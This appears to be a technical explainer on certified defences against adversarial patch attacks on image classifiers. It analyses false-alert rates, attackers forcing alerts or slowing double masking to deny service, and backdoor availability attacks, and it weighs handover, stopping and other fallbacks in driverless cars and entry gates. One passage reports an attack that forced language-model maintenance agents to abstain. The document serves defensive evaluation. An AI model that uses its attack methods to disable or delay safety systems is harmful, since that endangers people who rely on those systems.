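The same paper tested actual patches on 500 ImageNet images. With 16-pixel patches, the attack fooled the undefended transformer on 85.4% of them. Of the images that fooled it, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. With 32-pixel patches, the attack fooled the transformer on every image. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8%, and PatchCURE again for none.

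The 35.1% is below the table's guaranteed minimum of 38.7% because it leaves out the patched pictures that failed to fool the transformer. Across all 500 patched pictures, MRCert certified 44.2% with the correct label, which is above the minimum. The attack targeted the transformer and used no information about the recovery procedure, so 38.7% and 15.6% are the safer figures for planning.

PatchCURE still returned the correct label more often than MRCert, for 62.2% of the pictures with 32-pixel patches compared with 49.0%. A system that would act on the label with or without a certificate is better off with PatchCURE. MRCert makes sense only if the system does something different when the certificate is missing.

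Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. On ImageNette, which has ten classes, the round-trip figures were much higher, at 87.4% for 16-pixel patches and 66.7% for 32-pixel patches.

Certification does not yet work for larger patches. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor strip voting could certify a single 224-pixel image against two patches 48 pixels wide. A round-trip certificate in MRCert has the same condition as PatchCURE's for two patches. For strip voting, certification is impossible here because there are only 224 votes. A 48-pixel patch touches up to 66 strips that are 19 pixels wide, so with two patches the clean image would need a lead of more than 264 votes.

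## False alerts, forced alerts and denial of service

A detector's predictions often disagree on ordinary images, and an attacker can cause a disagreement on purpose. Anyone who relies on certified detection therefore needs to know how often the system will give no answer, both in normal use and under attack.

### Alerts without an attacker

Huang and colleagues report the share of clean images on which all of PatchCensor's predictions agree. Every other image raises an alert, so subtracting that share from 100% gives the clean alert rate. Combining this rate with their accuracy figures shows how many alerts were raised on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table makes this calculation for a patch covering 2% of the image. Food-101 is a benchmark of food photographs. Only the last row uses a model fine-tuned on masked images.

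| Test set | Clean alert rate | Alerts on correctly labelled images | Alerts on mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.7% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| Food-101 | 25.1% | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet | 26.5% | 14.6% | 11.9% |
| German traffic signs | 58.7% | 56.5% | 2.2% |
| German traffic signs, fine-tuned | 28.8% | 26.8% | 2.0% |

Nearly half of these alerts on ImageNet catch a wrong label, but almost none do on traffic signs, because the classifier without fine-tuning correctly labels 97.4% of all signs and 96% of those that trigger an alert. Fine-tuning halves the alert rate on signs, but barely lowers it on ImageNet (24.1%) and slightly raises it on Food-101 (29.1%).

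The false alert rate on clean images also depends on the patch size that the operator prepares for. On ImageNet without fine-tuning, it rises from 19.7% for a patch covering 0.5% of the image to 39.6% for 8.2% and 60.9% for 25%. Huang and colleagues suggest preparing for large patches so that the detector also catches natural obstructions, such as a blurred area on the lens. On traffic signs, a detector prepared for a 25% patch would raise an alert on 93.3% of clean images, or 71.1% after fine-tuning. Labels issued without an alert are somewhat more reliable when the detector is prepared for larger patches. On ImageNet, 91.4% of them are correct for a 2% patch and 94.8% for a 25% patch.

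These averages probably understate the nuisance in one respect, because false alerts would tend to cluster on the same few objects. If a mask hides the digits on a speed limit sign in one video frame, a mask will probably hide them in the next, so taking another picture would often produce another alert.

### One real attack among thousands of alerts

Suppose one picture in 10,000 contains an attack, and the detector raises an alert on it. At ImageNet's clean alert rate, the detector would also raise about 2,650 false alerts on the other 9,999 pictures.

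More generally, let q be the share of pictures that an attacker has patched, d the share of those that raise an alert, and a the clean alert rate. The probability that a given alert comes from an attack is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)a)

With q = 0.0001, d = 1 and a = 0.265, 0.04% of alerts are real. With the same q and d, there are about 970 false alerts per attack at CIFAR-10's clean alert rate, 2,880 for traffic signs with fine-tuning and 5,870 without it. A better detection rate can't help, because d is already 1. For half of all alerts to be real, either the clean alert rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, or the attacker would have to patch about 21% of all pictures.

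An alert is weak evidence of an attack because it multiplies the odds of one by d/a, which is at most 3.8 on ImageNet and 1.7 on traffic signs without fine-tuning. A driver or guard who receives thousands of false alarms for each real one will presumably stop treating them as signs of an attack. The operator can lower the false-alert rate with a confidence threshold like PatchGuard++'s, but this also lowers certified accuracy.

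### Forcing an alert

An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering needs to force an alert, not a wrong label. Certified detection doesn't prevent this, because a detector that raises an alert on every attacked image still meets the guarantee.

Forcing an alert is also much easier than getting a wrong label past the detector, because it takes a single disagreement instead of 37 matching wrong predictions. An ordinary patch attack already changes the unmasked prediction. On a certified image, that change is certain to trigger an alert, so certification also guarantees that the attack will deny the system an answer.

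Xiang and colleagues' attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures indicates how often an attacker could force an alert. It cut the undefended transformer's accuracy to 1.7% with one patch position and to zero with ten. Under the plain detection rule, that transformer would have had to raise an alert on every certified image whose label the patch changed, which at ten positions means every certified image. A detector with a certified accuracy of 74% can therefore give hardly any answers under attack.

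An attacker can force an alert without knowing that a detector exists. Someone who puts the toaster sticker beside a banana to get the label "toaster" may get an alert instead. The sticker then fails to cause a misclassification but still prevents the system from giving an answer.

An attacker who uploads pictures has to keep uploading them to cause more alerts, whereas a sticker on a road sign affects every passing camera until somebody removes it. The operator may therefore have to handle many alerts from a single sticker. Retaking the picture from another angle may clear up an ordinary false alert, but the new picture will contain the sticker too.

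Xiang and colleagues' main objection to certified detection is that an attacker can force the detector to abstain every time, which may cripple a system that has no human to fall back on. Their example is a level-5 autonomous vehicle, which drives itself everywhere without a driver. If such a car stopped whenever it couldn't read a sign, one sticker could stop a whole line of traffic.

Other kinds of abstaining systems have the same weakness. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that makes language-model agents for machine maintenance planning abstain and refer the case to human planners when sensor readings look too unfamiliar. A bound limits how often this happens on clean data, but it does not apply under attack. In a test, an attacker with access to the sensors forced abstention on about 96% of queries. Likewise, a clean alert rate predicts the normal workload but does not limit how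 many alerts an attacker can force.

### Is a refusal better than an error?

The usual reply is that a visible refusal does less harm than a silent mistake. Huang and colleagues argue that when a patch is present, warning the user is more reasonable than risking an imprecise answer. In driver assistance, for example, the driver would at least know that the system couldn't handle the situation. *ConfGuard* adds that forced abstention is "loud", so the attacker gives up secrecy and the operator learns that something is wrong.

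The second point is weaker for a detector with a high clean alert rate, since one more alert among thousands doesn't stand out. A pattern of alerts still can. If cars have read a particular sign without trouble for months and every car now raises an alert there, an attack or physical damage becomes a likely explanation. *ConfGuard* likewise treats an abstention rate far above the normal spread across machines as evidence of an attack. But a pattern takes time to appear, and by then the attack has already worked on several vehicles.

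Whether a refusal is better depends on its cost, and the published figures allow a rough calculation. Take the 74.3% certified detection and 62.1% certified recovery from Xiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet. Let a silent error cost 1 and a refusal cost c, where c is less than 1, and suppose that the attacker does as much damage as the certificates allow. The average cost per attacked picture is then:

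- **Detection:** 0.257 + 0.743c, because the attacker causes silent errors on the uncertified images and forces alerts on the rest.
- **Recovery:** 0.379, because the attacker causes silent errors on the uncertified images and can do nothing to the rest.

The two are equal when c is about 0.16, so in this worst case detection does less harm only if a refusal is less than about a sixth as harmful as a silent error. That condition seems easy to meet for a system sorting holiday photographs, but hard for a driverless car in fast traffic. The calculation leaves out false alerts on clean pictures, which count against detection. It also assumes that an attack exists for every uncertified image, which is nearly true for detection on ImageNet but may be too pessimistic for recovery.

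### Tampering with the model before deployment

Patch attackers can force alerts without access to the model's training. An attacker with that access can also disable systems that abstain for other reasons. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied systems that try to certify each input as it arrives and use a fallback when certification fails. They tampered with training so that a small mark on a picture made certification fail. On pictures without the mark, the model kept nearly all its accuracy and certificates, so a normal evaluation before deployment would have found little or nothing wrong.

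Their certificates covered small changes to every pixel, not patches, and most of the tests used small networks and handwritten digits. When the attacker controlled the training process, the certified share fell by as much as 95 percentage points, to zero. An attacker who could only insert bad training examples, making up 1% of the data, reduced it from 88.3% to 3.5%. On traffic signs, the largest drop from bad examples was 46 points. Of the three existing defences against tampering that the team tried, two failed to detect it and the third restored only part of the lost certification.

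Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost of handling an input as

total cost = model cost + r × fallback cost

where r is the share of inputs that go to the fallback. They estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify something. If a model run costs 1 unit and a human decision 1,000, a detector with ImageNet's 26.5% clean alert rate costs 266 units per picture on an ordinary day and 1,001 when an attacker forces an alert every time. A much better detector, with a clean alert rate of 1%, costs 11 units on an ordinary day and the same 1,001 under attack.

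The better detector is cheaper to run, but its operator is likely to hire far fewer people, so an attack would overwhelm them more easily. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store whose reviewers check whatever its malware detector can't certify. An attacker who makes many apps uncertifiable could exhaust the reviewers and delay everyone's updates. They advise that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not just the rare cases that appear in testing.

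Patch certificates offer some protection against this kind of tampering. A mark that fits inside the allowed square counts as a patch, and the proofs for masking hold for any base classifier, including a tampered one. A certified recovery defence would therefore still return the correct label on its certified images. Tampering remains a threat if the mark is larger than the square or spread over the whole picture.

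The owner of a system can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which an institution deliberately lowers its model's confidence on chosen kinds of input to deny service to the people concerned, while appearing to outsiders to be exercising ordinary caution. A dishonest owner could presumably do the same with a patch detector that raises alerts on low-confidence predictions, such as HiCert.

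### CrossCert's guarantee against forced alerts

Lorenz and colleagues wanted worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For patches, Zhou and colleagues provided one in their CrossCert paper of 2024. They call it unwavering certification:

- **Unwavering certification at x:** for every x′ in A(x), the system returns the same label as for x and raises no alert.

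A pure recovery defence satisfies this on all its certified images because it never raises an alert. This is harder for a defence that also has alerts. Adding the plain detection rule to PatchCleanser would not work, because that rule raises an alert whenever a patch changes a prediction, which is when PatchCleanser is needed to recover the label.

CrossCert instead compares two different recovery defences. It works as follows:

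1. Run a version of double masking to get one label.
2. Run strip voting to get another.
3. Return the label from double masking.
4. Raise an alert if the two labels differ, or if double masking had to return its default label.

The last condition requires a small change to double masking. PatchCleanser's second round checks only dissenting masks. If the mask that hides the patch belongs to the majority, PatchCleanser skips it and may reach the default even though the image is certified and the label is correct. CrossCert checks every mask, so on a certified image the mask that hides the patch always passes, and CrossCert never reaches the default, which could cause a needless alert.

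An image gets an unwavering certificate if both defences certify it for recovery and give it the same label. This is enough because no allowed patch can change either label, so the two labels always agree and double masking never reaches its default.

CrossCert can also certify detection for images on which one defence might fail. Suppose both defences label a clean photograph "dog", but only strip voting has a recovery certificate for it. If a patch makes double masking return "cat", strip voting still returns "dog" and the disagreement triggers an alert. If neither defence has a certificate, CrossCert may still certify detection by listing the wrong labels that a patch at each position might produce in each defence. If a patch in one corner could change the first defence's label only to "cat" and the second's only to "fox", it can't make them agree on a wrong label. This extra analysis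 raised certified detection on ImageNet from 61.1% to 63.2% against a 2% patch.

The table gives results for a vision transformer. All figures count only correctly labelled images.

| Test set and patch size | Unwavering | Certified recovery, ignoring alerts | Certified detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 44.7% | 61.9% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 39.5% | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 35.5% | 54.6% | 59.5% |
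| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | 52.5% | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 39.1% | 68.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 78.8% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 67.7% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

Strip voting seems to limit the figures in the first column. An unwavering certificate needs both defences, and strip voting with a transformer certifies only around 40% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. Using double masking twice would remove this limit, but two identical defences never disagree, so the system would lose the comparison that produces its alerts. The choice of network also matters. With a ResNet, the unwavering share on CIFAR-100 against a 2.4% patch was only 8.7%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen training settings.

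In the same experiments, PatchCensor certified detection for 66.2% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, and ViP did so for 74.0%. CrossCert's rate was 3 points lower than PatchCensor's and 11 points lower than ViP's. ViP benefited from better pretraining, which probably explains some of its lead. Certifying ImageNet with CrossCert took about 41 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, and double masking took 83% of that time.

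Out of every 1,000 ImageNet images facing a 2% patch, CrossCert's certificates divide up like this:

- About 395 keep the correct label with no alert.
- About 183 keep the correct label, but an attacker may be able to add an alert.
- About 53 get either the correct label or an alert.
- About 369 have no guarantee.

Double masking alone would guarantee the correct label, without alerts, for the first two groups. Adding CrossCert's alerts therefore protects 53 more images from silent errors and exposes 183 to forced alerts. By the same worst-case calculation as before, the alerts are worthwhile only if a refusal does less than about 23% as much harm as a silent error. The alerts may also catch some attacks on the 369 images without a guarantee, but the certificates can't show how many.

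CrossCert is easier to justify when compared with an ordinary detector, which can't guarantee an answer on any of these images once a patch changes the unmasked label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an automatic passport gate, which should recognise a traveller without calling an officer even if an injury or an object hides part of the face. A gate that can answer 40% of the time under the worst attack sends fewer people to the officer than one an attacker can shut down completely.

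### Slowing down a recovery system

Recovery without alerts doesn't guarantee availability either, because the correct answer may arrive too late. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes attacks that make a model do extra computation and may leave its output unchanged. It compares them to older attacks on software, in which a carefully chosen input forces a program into its slowest path. Small devices with tight limits on time and energy are the most exposed.

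Double masking has a slow path because each mask whose prediction differs from the majority triggers a second round of masking. With 36 masks, 35 of which trigger a second round, the number of predictions rises from 36 to 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296, or to 666 if the system reuses stored results.

An ordinary attack doesn't come close to this. If the patch turns every prediction it can reach into "cat", usually only the mask that hides the patch will yield a different label, and the total roughly doubles to 72. An attacker who wants to cause delay would try to produce many different wrong labels under different masks.

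Suppose that, for a certified photograph of a dog, two masks give "dog" and the other 34 each give a different wrong label. "Dog" is the majority with two votes. The second round tests all 34 wrong labels and rejects them, because adding the mask that hides the patch always changes the answer back to "dog". The defence then returns the correct label after 1,260 predictions. At Xiang and colleagues' speed of about 17 milliseconds per prediction, this would take 21 seconds, compared with an average of 0.67 seconds for a clean picture. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly 300 metres in 21 seconds and about 9 metres in 0.67 seconds.

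This example is a worst case rather than an experimental result, and a single patch that produces so many different labels may be hard to find. A smaller attack could still do damage, since ten dissenters would require 396 predictions. The definition of certified recovery doesn't limit how long the answer may take, so if the system misses a deadline, the operator needs a fallback after all, even though every certificate remains valid.

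Challenger masking removes most of the delay, since it needs at most 71 predictions, which would take about 1.2 seconds at the same speed. Xiang and colleagues also suggest running the predictions in parallel on several graphics cards, or defending only some frames of a video. Running them in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation, so an attacker could still drain a battery or tie up a shared server.

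Using fewer masks also lowers the maximum number of predictions per image. With four masks, double masking needs at most 10 distinct predictions, but it certifies far fewer images. By contrast, MRCert applies up to four masks at once, which makes the number of possible combinations grow steeply.

The plain detection rule and strip voting avoid the slowdown altogether, because they make the same number of predictions whatever the picture contains.

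## Choosing a response to an alert

The detection theorem doesn't cover what the system does after an alert, but how much harm the alert prevents depends on that response. The best response depends on how bad a wrong label would be, what else the system can do and how much time it has. A photo library can leave a picture unsorted for a week, but a car approaching a junction has a few seconds to decide, and continuing at the same speed is one of the options it must weigh.

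Lorenz and colleagues sort fallbacks into two groups. Some keep the answers coming but make them worse, such as a simpler model or a set of hand-written rules. Others protect the quality of the answers but make them slower, more expensive or unavailable, such as a human reviewer or a refusal. For the first group, the average usefulness of the system is

total usefulness = (1 − a) × model usefulness + a × fallback usefulness

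where a is the share of inputs that go to the fallback.

It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula because alerts are more common on hard pictures. On clean ImageNet images, PatchCensor's transformer is right about 91% of the time when there is no alert and about 55% when there is one. A backup model that scores 75% on the whole test set may do much worse on the pictures that reach it. An operator should therefore test the backup model on pictures that triggered alerts.

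### Handing over to a person

Xiang and Mittal suggested that a car return control to its driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows how much that involves. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without the driver, at up to 130 km/h. They work on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The rules came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to them. A handover works like this:

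1. **Before any problem**, the system keeps checking that a driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or an input to the controls. It also requests a handover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.
2. **When something unforeseen comes up** that requires a handover, the system asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. It goes on driving in the meantime, and makes the request more urgent within four seconds.
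3. **If the driver doesn't respond**, the system starts a safe stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It may start sooner only after a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The driver may well take over after passing the sign that caused the alert, so the car must handle that sign without help. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems*, an overview by BASt, the German road research institute that supported the drafting of the rules, likewise states that if sudden danger leaves no time for a handover, the system must respond on its own, for example by emergency braking or swerving.

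The ten seconds are a legal minimum, and drivers may not be ready by then. Someone who was watching a film has to look up, take in the traffic and work out what is wrong. The regulation helps by requiring the car to switch off entertainment on its own screens when the request starts. A specific message would also help, such as "speed limit unclear" rather than "image predictions disagree".

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. After fine-tuning, PatchCensor still raises an alert on 28.8% of clean traffic signs. If a car read one sign a minute and requested a handover at every alert, it would interrupt the driver about every three and a half minutes, almost always when there was no attack. Many drivers would presumably switch the system off, or take the wheel out of habit without looking for a problem. The manufacturer has to declare which kinds of situation trigger a handover request, so it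 seems free to choose a less sensitive rule, such as requiring alerts on several frames.

A reviewer at a desk has more time but may see hundreds of alerts a day. If the screen shows the system's suggested label, the reviewer may start to approve it without checking. The operator can hide the suggestion until the reviewer has chosen, and mix in pictures with known answers to measure how carefully reviewers are checking. Even a careful reviewer can't identify an object that the patch covers completely.

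### Slowing down or stopping

The regulation's safe stop is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in the least risky place it can reach. Braking at that rate from 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and 163 metres. If the car keeps its speed during the handover request, it stops about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the alert. From 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

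To stop safely, the car needs cameras or other sensors that the patch hasn't affected, because it must still track where it is going. A stationary car can also be a hazard. Under the United Nations rules, it may not move off again without manual input, and the automated system stays off until the next engine start. The rules are written for cars with somebody inside to restart them.

Slowing down is often enough, and the masked predictions can help choose a safe speed. On a detection-certified image, an attacker can add wrong labels to the one-mask predictions, but the true label is always among them because at least one mask hides the patch. If the predictions on a speed limit sign are split between 50 and 80, a car driving at 50 obeys the limit in either case.

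This works only when some action is acceptable for every label on the list. If an attacker adds "stop" to the list for a sign on a fast road, braking hard is dangerous if the label is false, and driving on is dangerous if it is true. Attackers can also exploit a fixed response, such as assuming the lowest speed limit after every alert, because anyone with a sticker can trigger it.

### Taking another look

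A second picture is easy to take and often helps with ordinary false alerts. If alerts on successive pictures were independent, PatchCensor's clean alert rate of 26.5% would produce three alerts in a row on only 1.9% of clean scenes. Successive pictures of a real scene resemble each other, so the benefit is smaller.

Retaking the picture until the alert disappears weakens the guarantee under attack, because each new view gives the attacker another chance to get a wrong label through without an alert. PatchCensor certifies 67.2% of ImageNet images. If three views were independent, all three would be certified only 30% of the time, so 70% of the time the attacker would have at least one uncertified view to exploit. The 70% figure is a worst case, since the same sticker would have to work from whichever angle was vulnerable. It is safer to act only when two or more views give the same label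 without an alert.

Moving closer can also invalidate the certificate, since a sticker that is 32 pixels wide at 40 metres is about 64 pixels wide at 20 metres.

A different source of information is usually better than another picture from the same camera. A map may list the speed limit, and a depth sensor can detect an obstacle without identifying it. The system can also use more computation on the original picture. Lorenz and colleagues list a slower but more precise certifier as one possible fallback, and Huang and colleagues suggest running a fast method on most frames and PatchCensor on the critical ones.

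### Refusing and keeping a record

Some systems can respond to an alert by refusing to act. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an authentication system that denies access when it can't reliably identify someone. Legitimate users then need another way to get access, such as a card or a staffed phone line. Otherwise, an attacker can lock everyone out by forcing alerts.

A useful log includes the original picture, the time and place, the prediction under each mask and what the system did next. The individual predictions show which masks changed the answer. If those masks cover the same spot on a wall day after day, somebody should inspect the wall. A single alert is harder to interpret, since a mask that hides a dog's head can produce the same pattern as one that hides a patch.

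The regulation on lane keeping also requires a data storage system that shows how the lane-keeping system and the driver interacted. After a crash, this could help establish whether the car had signalled for help and whether anyone had responded. But a log doesn't protect the person affected by the current image, and a log of faces at a door creates its own privacy risk.

### Returning a label and a flag together

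The remaining response is to act on a recovered label. A system can provide one without giving up detection, because double masking already makes all the predictions that a detector needs:

1. Run double masking and return its label.
2. Add a flag if the first-round predictions were not unanimous.

The flag requires no extra runs of the classifier. Xiang and colleagues' paper does not include this combination, but two guarantees follow from its algorithm with a short proof. Let x be a clean image with true label y, and let M* be a mask that hides the patch.

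- **If x has a detection certificate, a wrong label always carries a flag.** The prediction under M* is y. If there is no flag, all the one-mask predictions agree, so they are all y, and double masking returns y. A wrong label can therefore appear only with a flag.
- **If x has a recovery certificate, the label is always right.** The flag doesn't change the label, so the proof for double masking applies as before.

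In the first attack on the dog photograph, only mask A hides the patch, and the system returns "dog" with a flag. In the variant where A and C together hide the dog's head and legs, the system returns the wrong label, "cat", but with a flag that warns the user.

Of every 1,000 images in Xiang and colleagues' comparison of the two guarantees, 621 had both certificates and would keep the right label, though an attacker might add a flag. Another 122 had only a detection certificate and would get either the right label or a flag. An attacker can force the flag as easily as an ordinary alert, and CrossCert was built to limit this problem.

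The combined system behaves like a detector if the operator uses the fallback for every flagged label, and like a recovery defence if the operator acts on every flagged label. The operator can also decide case by case. A car might obey a flagged "stop" but not a flagged "speed limit 120", since wrongly stopping at a quiet junction is less dangerous than wrongly speeding up.

Let w be the loss from acting on a wrong label, f the loss from using the fallback, and p the probability that a flagged label is right. Acting on the label has the lower expected loss if (1 − p)w < f. On clean ImageNet images that raise an alert, PatchCensor's ordinary label is right about 55% of the time. If a recovered label is right about as often, acting on it makes sense only if f is more than about 0.45w.

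The label that double masking recovers may be more trustworthy when an attack caused the flag. Clean pictures are flagged mainly because they are hard to classify, whereas a patch can trigger a flag on an easy picture whose label double masking then recovers. However, the user can't tell whether an attack caused a given flag.

### Using only certified labels after a flag

A certificate for the picture that arrives can separate some of the flagged labels from the rest. MRCert issues such certificates, which prove that the system would return the same label for the clean original. The operator can then use three tiers:

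1. Act on a label without a flag.
2. For a flagged picture, run MRCert and act on its label if it has a certificate.
3. Otherwise, use the fallback.

An attacker can't force the fallback on an image with a round-trip certificate, but few ImageNet images have one against a 32-pixel patch. Recovery helps much more on easier tasks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures from the ten-class ImageNette with 32-pixel patches. All 500 fooled the undefended transformer, and MRCert returned a certified correct label for 80.2% of them. With 16-pixel patches, it did so for 88.1% of the pictures that fooled the transformer. The guaranteed shares, 66.7% for 32-pixel patches and 87.4% for 16-pixel patches, are still better for planning.

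The middle tier gives up part of the detection guarantee. The classifier labels the earlier dog photograph correctly under any single mask, but labels it "cat" whenever A and C are both in place. An attacker could put a patch where only C hides it and make the classifier predict "cat" whenever the patch is not hidden. With A in place, the prediction is then "cat" whatever other masks are added, so MRCert certifies "cat".

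That certificate is valid, because MRCert also returns "cat" for the clean photograph. But the photograph has a detection certificate too, and a system that always used the fallback after a flag would have avoided the mistake. The middle tier therefore suits systems in which the fallback is expensive and MRCert rarely mislabels clean pictures. The system must also be able to wait about 2.4 seconds for MRCert to certify a picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres.

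### Detection alone or recovery alone

Many buyers will still have to choose between a detector and a recovery defence. The calculation below uses published ImageNet figures to compare PatchCensor, without fine-tuning, to PatchCleanser when each defends against one patch covering 2% of the image. Neither paper makes this comparison. The calculation assigns a loss of zero to a correct label, w to a wrong label without an alert, and f to an alert, where f is less than w.

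On clean images, PatchCensor gives the right label without an alert 67.2% of the time, raises an alert 26.5% of the time and gives a wrong label without an alert 6.3% of the time. PatchCleanser is right 83.9% of the time and wrong 16.1%. The average costs are therefore 0.063w + 0.265f and 0.161w, and detection is cheaper if

f < (0.161 − 0.063)w / 0.265 ≈ 0.37w

If every input is attacked and, as before, the attacker does as much damage as the certificates allow, the expected loss is 0.328w + 0.672f for PatchCensor and 0.379w for PatchCleanser. Detection therefore has the lower expected loss only if f is below about 0.08w.

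| Share of pictures attacked | Cost of detection | Cost of recovery | Detection is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063w + 0.265f | 0.161w | f < 0.37w |
| 10% | 0.090w + 0.306f | 0.183w | f < 0.31w |
| 50% | 0.196w + 0.469f | 0.270w | f < 0.16w |
| All | 0.328w + 0.672f | 0.379w | f < 0.08w |

An operator who expects one attack in 10,000 pictures can use the first row for the average cost. But a sticker on a road sign appears in every picture of that sign, so the last row applies to those pictures, even if attacks are rare elsewhere.

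The value of f must include the fallback's own mistakes. If a guard is wrong on 5% of alerts, and each mistake does as much harm as a wrong label, f is at least 0.05w before counting the guard's time. That is most of the 0.08w allowed under constant attack. A fallback that is wrong on 10% of alerts exceeds the limit even if it is instant and free.

The thresholds also depend on the networks. PatchCensor's transformer labels 81.8% of clean images correctly, while PatchCleanser's labels 84.8% correctly without a defense. If recovery used the weaker network and lost no accuracy, the clean threshold would rise from 0.37w to about 0.45w. Fine-tuning PatchCensor raises the clean threshold to about 0.40w and the worst-case threshold to 0.11w. In the earlier comparison, which used a detector on PatchCleanser's own transformer, the worst-case threshold was 0.16w.

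The worst-case assumption is the weakest, because an uncertified image is not always vulnerable. If attackers could defeat PatchCleanser on only 32% of images instead of 37.9%, while still defeating PatchCensor on every image it doesn't certify, recovery would have a lower expected loss under constant attack even if alerts caused no loss. The calculation also treats all wrong labels as equally bad and ignores computing time. For a particular system, results on its own images would be a better basis for the choice than the ImageNet figures.

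### A door, a dashboard and a driverless car

A building-entry camera should usually favour detection. Letting a stranger in could do serious harm, while asking an employee for a card takes perhaps half a minute. The cost of the fallback is well below 0.08w, so a flagged label should not open the door.

The value of f stays low only if the guard can keep up with the alerts. If 1,000 people arrive each day, 5% of them trigger an alert and each check takes 30 seconds, the guard spends 25 minutes a day on alerts. A sticker in the camera's view that triggers an alert for everyone would raise this to more than eight hours and cause a long queue in the morning. Card readers that work without the guard would keep f low during such an attack. The building's owner should also check certified accuracy for each employee, since an intruder can choose whom to impersonate.

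When a driver-assistance system shows the speed limit on the dashboard, the driver should already be paying attention. The United Nations rules for driver control assistance systems classify them as partial automation, meaning they perform only part of the driving. After an alert, the display can go blank or show the recovered limit beside a question mark with almost no downside.

Sounding a chime at every alert would be a mistake, because the fine-tuned PatchCensor raises alerts on 28.8% of clean traffic signs. It gives a wrong label without an alert on only 0.9%, and its underlying classifier is right on 97.1%. If a recovery defence could match that accuracy, detection would be the better choice on clean signs only if f were below about 0.07w, far less than the 0.37w for ImageNet. If the system also controls the car's speed, it could ignore a flagged label that would make the car go faster.

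A driverless car most needs a recovered label. A wrong label can kill someone, but stopping in traffic is also dangerous, so the harm from stopping (f) may be a large fraction of the harm from a wrong label (w). The car could use the label together with a map, its other sensors and a lower speed, and stop only if it can't find a safe way to continue. The flag is still useful because the car can use it to decide when to rely less on the camera.

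Remote staff could help with some alerts, but probably not all of them. If 100 cars each read one sign a minute, a clean alert rate of 28.8% would produce about 29 requests a minute. At 20 seconds per request, handling them would take about ten people working without a break. If every sign raised an alert, it would take about 33. An operator would do better to reserve remote help for cars that can't continue safely, and to share the location of repeated alerts so that other cars can avoid the road until someone has inspected the sign.
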